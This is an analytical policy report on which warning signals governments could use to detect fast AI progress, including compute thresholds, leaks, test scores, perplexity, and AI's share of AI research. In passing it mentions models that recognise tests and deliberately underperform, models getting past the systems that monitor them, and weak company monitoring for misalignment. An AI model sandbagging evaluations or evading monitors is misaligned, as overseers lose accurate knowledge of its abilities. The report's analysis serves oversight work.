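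METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR described the Risk Report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

The review is a reason to let independent experts see confidential material, because the public learned of the problem without seeing the sensitive examples. But METR could see that material only because Anthropic allowed it to. A company with more to hide could refuse, and California would not require it to accept an audit.

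### When companies tell the government first

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*.

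The companies responded on 5 December with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, but did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

There are good reasons to tell a government first. Security researchers often give a software company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, because criminals can use the details immediately. Replacing a widely used form of encryption could take years, so publishing a working attack could do great damage. The public also learned quite soon that the weaknesses existed, though the details stayed secret.

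Disclosure laws would have been a poor way to learn about these findings. A model that discovers a way to break a code has not necessarily harmed anyone or deceived its developer, so the discovery need not be a critical safety incident under SB 53. It might appear in a quarterly summary if the company considered it a catastrophic risk. But SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so a contract with secrecy terms might keep the discovery even from California's emergency office.

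The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, keeping a weakness secret for long mainly delays the people who need to replace the vulnerable systems.

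The NSA also has mixed motives, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. An agency like that may want to keep a weakness secret longer than the public's safety requires. Its British counterpart, GCHQ, kept its work on public-key cryptography secret for more than two decades.

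## Which warning signals could governments rely on?

A government can judge a warning signal by how much lead time it gives, how many advances it misses, how often it raises a false alarm, and how easily a company could hide or game it. No signal does well on all four. The table roughly rates each signal and shows which ones officials could obtain without a company's cooperation.

| Signal | Lead time | What it misses | False alarms | Ease of hiding or gaming | Public? |
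|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, chips, spending | Years | Gains from better methods | Many | Buildings hard to hide, their use easy | Yes |
| Training compute thresholds | Weeks to months | Efficient models | Many | Moderate | No |
| Papers | Months to years | Private methods | Very many | Easy | Yes |
| Job adverts | Months at best | Most advances | Many | Easy | Yes |
| Leaks and whistleblowers | Days to months | Well-kept secrets | Some | Hard to prevent entirely | Partly |
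| Scores of released models | None before internal use | Private models | Some | Easy, by not releasing | Yes |
| Tests during training | Weeks to months | Abilities nobody tests for | Fewer | Moderate | No |
| Pre-training loss | Weeks to months | Gains from reinforcement learning | Some | Moderate | Rarely |
| AI's share of AI research | Unknown, perhaps months | New ideas from people | Some | Easy without an audit | Partly |

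### Buildings, chips and money

Outsiders can estimate the capacity of large data centres even in countries that disclose little. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Chip sales and company spending are also fairly visible. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, with as much computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the same quarter, compared with $433 million in 2023.

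These figures indicate roughly how much a company could train, but not what it is training. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's and New York's laws, would occupy about 32,000 such chips for 90 days. That is less than 2% of the computing power that Broadcom shipped in one quarter. A company could fit the run into its normal operations without building anything or using noticeably more electricity.

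Chip counts also understate how many AI agents a company can run. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Satellite photographs would not show whether a company had switched a large share of its chips from serving customers to running AI agents that do research.

#### Why fixed compute thresholds weaken

Lawmakers use training compute as a threshold because a company can calculate it before a run begins. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in several countries assumed larger pre-training runs were the main route to better AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning models. Laws can also count the compute used for reinforcement learning, as California's does, but the total is still an unreliable measure of capability. Epoch AI points out that different kinds of training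 add different amounts of capability per unit of compute. For example, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

In December 2026 Anthropic gave the clearest evidence yet that a compute threshold can miss important models. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. He added that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user notes that McCandlish's figure includes post-training, and worries that it undermines proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the strongest models, Mythos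 and Fable, could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June. Its own interests point the other way, since McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. But a lower threshold also becomes outdated. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold keeps up with them for

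t = log 10 / log g

years. That is about two years if g is 3 and one year if g is 10. Each reduction also brings in more harmless models, so officials have more reports to read for every one that matters. A compute threshold is still a useful way to decide which companies must report, but it is a poor way to tell which model is dangerous.

### Papers, silence and people

Published papers gave early hints of most advances since 2012, but they gave many more hints of advances that never came. In the recent cases, governments would have learned little from a sudden stop in publication, because the leading companies had already stopped describing their best methods.

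Job adverts are a newer source. Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's adverts daily, so an analyst can see when either company starts hiring for an unfamiliar kind of work or stops hiring junior researchers. Either change could have an ordinary cause, such as a new product or a tighter budget. A company can also write vague adverts or recruit through friends. None of the eight cases from 2012 to 2026 had a known warning in a job advert, so adverts are mainly useful for deciding what to ask a company.

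Leaks can reveal a model that no public measurement would detect. But the rumours about Q* were too vague to act on, and the leak about Mythos came too late. A company could also try to discredit a real leak by spreading false ones, since people who have heard many exaggerated claims about AI will probably dismiss the next one.

Whistleblowers without evidence are also easy to dismiss, because a claim like "our model is speeding up research enormously" sounds like advertising. Logs of the model doing the research would be much more convincing. Legal protection therefore works best if it covers employees who show confidential records to a government office whose technical staff can check them. Even then, fewer people will be in a position to report a problem as AI takes over more of the work.

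### Test scores, before and after release

Public scores showed the arrival of reasoning models, but only after a delay. Epoch AI cites a 2024 acceleration in its own index and a 40% acceleration in METR's *time horizon* in October of that year. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Analysts dated both accelerations by looking back at later scores, so nobody could have issued a warning at the time.

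The choice of tests also affects whether an index shows a break in the trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compares Anthropic's capability index with Epoch AI's. His best guess is that they differ because Anthropic's includes more coding and work by agents, while Epoch AI's top scores depend more on mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because he thinks coding and agent work matter more for AI that improves AI. A model can also lead overall without leading in every skill. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch AI's index, 166, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. But it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

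High scores can also cause false alarms. In November, Epoch AI gave some of its staff's work to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on its index. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Tests during training give much better warning because they can happen before anyone uses the model. An inspector who had seen what Anthropic saw early in Mythos's training could have warned a government before staff first used the model, at least six weeks before the public announcement. Testers could start even earlier by giving small models hints, which helps predict what a larger model will do without them.

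These tests still miss abilities that nobody thinks to look for. They can also understate a model's ability if the testers give it poor tools or too little computing time, or if it recognises the test and deliberately does badly. A company under pressure to keep its model below some limit would have a reason not to test it thoroughly. Outside evaluators can reduce this risk if they choose the tests themselves and can train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

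### Could perplexity be a common yardstick?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies compare their progress by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this prediction, and that later techniques mainly put it to use. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

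Suppose a text has n tokens, and a model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ before it sees them. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is

L = −(1/n)(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely choices. OpenAI measured its models on some of its own private code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, which is a perplexity of about 2.7 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

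In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, a sevenfold acceleration that outsiders had not seen. Nine months at the new rate puts progress about four and a half years ahead of the old trend.

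Public scores gave little sign of the break in loss. Seven months after it, in mid-September 2026, OpenAI's best released model was GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models passes through about 166 at that date. Better pre-training may take time to affect test scores, or it may have kept them rising at the usual pace as gains from other sources slowed.

The break is large partly because earlier progress was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 because OpenAI was improving its models mainly through post-training. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test dataset is small.

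#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he thinks it is a poor basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

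OpenAI's own models are his best evidence. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A government watching only loss would have missed o1 and o3. It would have paid more attention to GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss but was less capable than either. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A large fall in loss is therefore a good reason to investigate, but an unchanged loss doesn't rule out an advance.

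Kaplan also expects companies to respond to a limit on loss, perhaps by putting more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be harder to make safe. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) explains that they could also spend the time looking for better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share this concern in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. If a company kept discovering methods it was not allowed to use, it could improve its models very quickly once the limit rose or the company decided to break it. A thief who stole those methods could do the same.

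Kaplan says the measure is easy to game, and Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A very capable model that never writes the letter Z would give every Z in the test a probability of zero, making its perplexity infinite. Inspectors would spot this easily, but a company could use subtler methods, such as changing how it divides text into tokens or training the model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch the worst cases by reading the training code and data. They support the proposal overall, but would prefer one that also limits research into better methods.

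Different companies also measure loss on different texts, so nobody can yet compare OpenAI's numbers with Anthropic's. An independent body could fix this by keeping a private collection of text and testing every company's models on it.

Most of these objections are to limits on loss, and they are weaker against using loss as a warning. A company that only has to report its loss gains less from distorting it. Published loss curves have also revealed models that outsiders could not have measured. OpenAI's curve includes an unreleased model from November. Anthropic's includes three, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Outsiders learned of that model within about five weeks, but only because Kaplan chose to publish.

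### How much of AI research is AI doing?

An AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the warning time that every other signal gives, because later models would arrive sooner. Companies have begun to publish figures on this speedup, but Tadepalli notes that each reports different statistics and that no agreed measure exists.

OpenAI's figures are the most detailed. In March 2026, its agents working without human help completed an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, that had risen to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, success rates ranged from 25% for writing the code that runs models for users to 79% for monitoring training runs.

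These percentages cover tasks that people chose to give the agents. The success rate could rise because staff learned which tasks suit the agents, even if the model stayed the same. It could also fall because the model improved and staff trusted it with harder work. The task lengths are estimates, and a task that takes a person four hours may contribute only a little to a research project's success.

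Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work would be a misleading guide to speed. If AI takes over a share a of the work and does it k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Suppose AI's share of research work, a, is 46%, and AI does that share almost instantly. Research would be about 1.9 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 54%. If AI's share doubled to 92%, research would be 12.5 times as fast. A government that saw little effect from the first half of automation could therefore badly underestimate the effect of the second half. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on selected tasks, so a is probably lower.

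Other evidence suggests a modest effect so far. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from early 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times a few months later. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that overall progress will probably grow more slowly than its individual measures. It also announces an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, OpenAI's agents still completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. The two claims are compatible, because an intern works under human direction, but the name of a milestone gives little information about what the system can do.

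#### Spending, code and ideas

Researchers' use of agents is growing much faster than those success rates. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, measured at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth a day. Monthly doubling would mean about a 4,000-fold increase in a year, so it can't last long. Spending also measures effort rather than results, so wasteful use raises it as much as useful use does.

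Epoch AI measured output without relying on a company's own report by examining contributions to the code of Codex, a programming tool that OpenAI develops in public. In the second quarter of 2025, contributors added code that Epoch AI classed as very high effort on about 2% of working days, compared with about 8% a year later. This suggests that AI is helping people produce much more substantial code, but Codex is a product, and the measure doesn't cover the experiments and ideas that make up much of AI research. OpenAI could also end this signal by making the work private.

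Neither spending nor code shows whether AI can come up with new ideas. A more direct test would be to ask a model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it has not seen.

Success on such a test would be a serious warning, because it would show that a model can make the kind of discovery that improves its successors. But one method is a small sample, and outsiders can test only the models they have access to. The test also becomes less useful over time, since any published method will be in newer models' training data. A government could keep the test useful by asking researchers for methods they have not yet published and running it on companies' internal models.

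#### The number that would help most

Tadepalli's model of AI research shows which missing figure matters most. It asks when AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no extra chips or human researchers. Two returns must both be greater than 1:

- **Efficiency:** how many times the research output from each unit of computing power doubles when total past research doubles.
- **Capability:** how many times the limit set by tasks that only people can do doubles when total past research doubles.

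If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. From recent data, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, though both ranges are wide and include values below 1. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations.

Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. OpenAI's November report covers agent use, staff time, code, experiments and a capability index. These mostly measure how busy the agents are and how good the models have become. Officials would learn more if companies also reported how much computing power their newest methods save on a fixed set of tasks.

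### Testing the signals on past advances

The next table rates the public signals for each of the eight advances from 2012 to 2026. A "weak" signal pointed in the right direction but gave little idea of the advance's size or timing. Test results include those for a system closely related to the final one.

| Advance | Counting back from | Hardware or money | Papers | Leaks | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
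| AlexNet | Contest results, October 2012 | None | 3 months | None known | 3 months |
| AlphaGo | First match, October 2015 | None | 10 months | None known | None |
| GPT-3 | Limited release, June 2020 | 11 months, weak | Almost 5 months | None known | 2 weeks |
| AlphaFold 2 | Release of code, July 2021 | None | Over 2 years, weak | None known | Over 7 months |
| o1 | Release, September 2024 | General growth only | 16 months, weak | 10 months, weak | None |
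| OpenAI's Olympiad model | Release, after 28 August 2025 | General growth only | Over 7 months, weak | None known | At least 40 days |
| Mythos Preview | Limited release, April 2026 | General growth only | None | 12 days | None |
| Riemann proof | Announcement, November 2026 | General growth only | 6 weeks, weak | None known | 3 months, weak |

Papers would have given some warning of seven of the eight advances in the table. The exception was Mythos, where an early warning would have mattered most. The table also includes only successful advances, so it can't show how often papers would have raised false alarms. An official who had treated every equally promising paper as a warning would have lost credibility long before 2026.

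The lead times are shorter if they are measured to the day staff first used the model. The leak about Mythos came 30 days after staff began using it. The Olympiad results came from a model that OpenAI already had, and Anthropic's staff were using a strong mathematical model months before the Riemann proof. For most of the other signals, nobody outside the companies knows when internal use began.

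Compute thresholds would have missed all four advances up to 2020. GPT-3, the largest of them, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is below even Europe's threshold of 10²⁵. The test is slightly unfair because lawmakers chose their thresholds with later models in mind.

Confidential signals are harder to evaluate because most of the records are private. Kaplan's figures show that tracking loss would not have revealed o1's advance. Tests during training very likely would have, because o1's contest scores rose steadily as OpenAI gave it more reinforcement learning. Such tests did reveal Mythos's advance. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but in both the developer had strong evidence before the public did.

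### A small secret project with a new idea

How well these signals work depends on the kind of project. Suppose Byrnes is right that someone could train a human-level system on a consumer graphics card. A card running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for a year would perform about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 30,000 times less than the American threshold. The project would need few staff and no new building or outside investors. Disclosure laws aimed at large developers would not apply to it.

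The best chance of a warning would come earlier, if the idea grew out of published research. A government could pay specialists to test the methods in promising papers with two or three different amounts of compute, looking for any whose advantage grows with compute, like the university group's method in the invented case.

Even a fairly accurate test would flag mostly harmless papers if decisive ideas are rare. Suppose officials test 1,000 papers, one of which contains a decisive idea. If the test detects that idea 80% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will flag about 50 harmless papers, and a flagged paper will have less than a 2% chance of being the important one. If officials retest the flagged papers with a larger, independent test that is equally accurate, a paper flagged again will have about a 20% chance, which might justify visiting the researchers but would hardly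 justify declaring an emergency.

This approach also fails if the inventors never publish, or if the idea is useless until someone gets every part right. The only warning may then be a colleague's report of what the group has built, which could come days before the system is in use, or after. Governments can do little about this beyond protecting people who make such reports and giving them somewhere to report.

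### A leading company scaling known methods

A large company leaves many more traces. Officials can track its data centres for years, estimate its spending each quarter and extend the trend in its released models' scores. They would then know roughly what to expect, but the date would still be uncertain by many months, and they could not tell when a particular training run had started.

With legal access to company information, governments could get much earlier warning. A company can use small training runs to forecast a large model's loss before training it, and further tests can estimate some of the model's abilities. In the invented case of the San Francisco company, a government that received the forecast in January would have more than three months' warning before staff began using the model. Under the existing American rules, it would receive its first summary about eight weeks after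 staff began using the model.

A law could require a company to report a new model based on how it compares with the company's existing models, instead of on a fixed number of FLOP. For example, the company might have to notify a regulator whenever it forecasts that a new model will be clearly better than its best existing one, and again before any staff use the model. This rule would keep working as methods improved. It would also need to require a separate check after reinforcement learning, since a company could otherwise turn an old pre-trained model into a much stronger one without having to report it.

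### Which signals work together?

Combining signals helps most when each covers another's weakness. Chip counts show how much computing a company could do, and loss shows how well its pre-training is working. Tests after post-training can measure gains that loss doesn't reflect. According to Faisal, Kaplan similarly wants companies to track not only loss but also how capable a model is after post-training, whether it can get past the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

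Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the company divides its computing power among different purposes. The last measure would help officials understand how a company uses its chips. If a company's capacity doubled while its customers' use stayed flat and its internal agents used the added capacity, officials would have good reason to ask what those agents were building.

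Several weak signals can also add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a company is about to use a decisive model internally. They then see three signs, each three times as likely to appear if the company is about to do this as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:19 to 27:19, a probability of about 59%. If two of the signs turn out to be newspaper stories based on the same anonymous source, only two independent signs remain and the probability is about 32%.

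Public signals are most useful for deciding where to look. A leak, unusual job adverts or an unexpected mathematical proof would rarely justify stopping a company's work, but could justify demanding its latest test results within a day or two. A government without the power to demand them would have to wait for more public evidence, which might not appear until the model had been in use for weeks.

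Governments need access to the company to get forecasts from small training runs, results of tests done before internal use, the division of computing power, and reliable figures on research automation. Companies volunteer some of this information now. OpenAI published its loss curve even though this helped competitors, and Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. A company could stop publishing results or end evaluators' access just when its results became most alarming, so a government that intends to rely on these signals needs a legal right to them.
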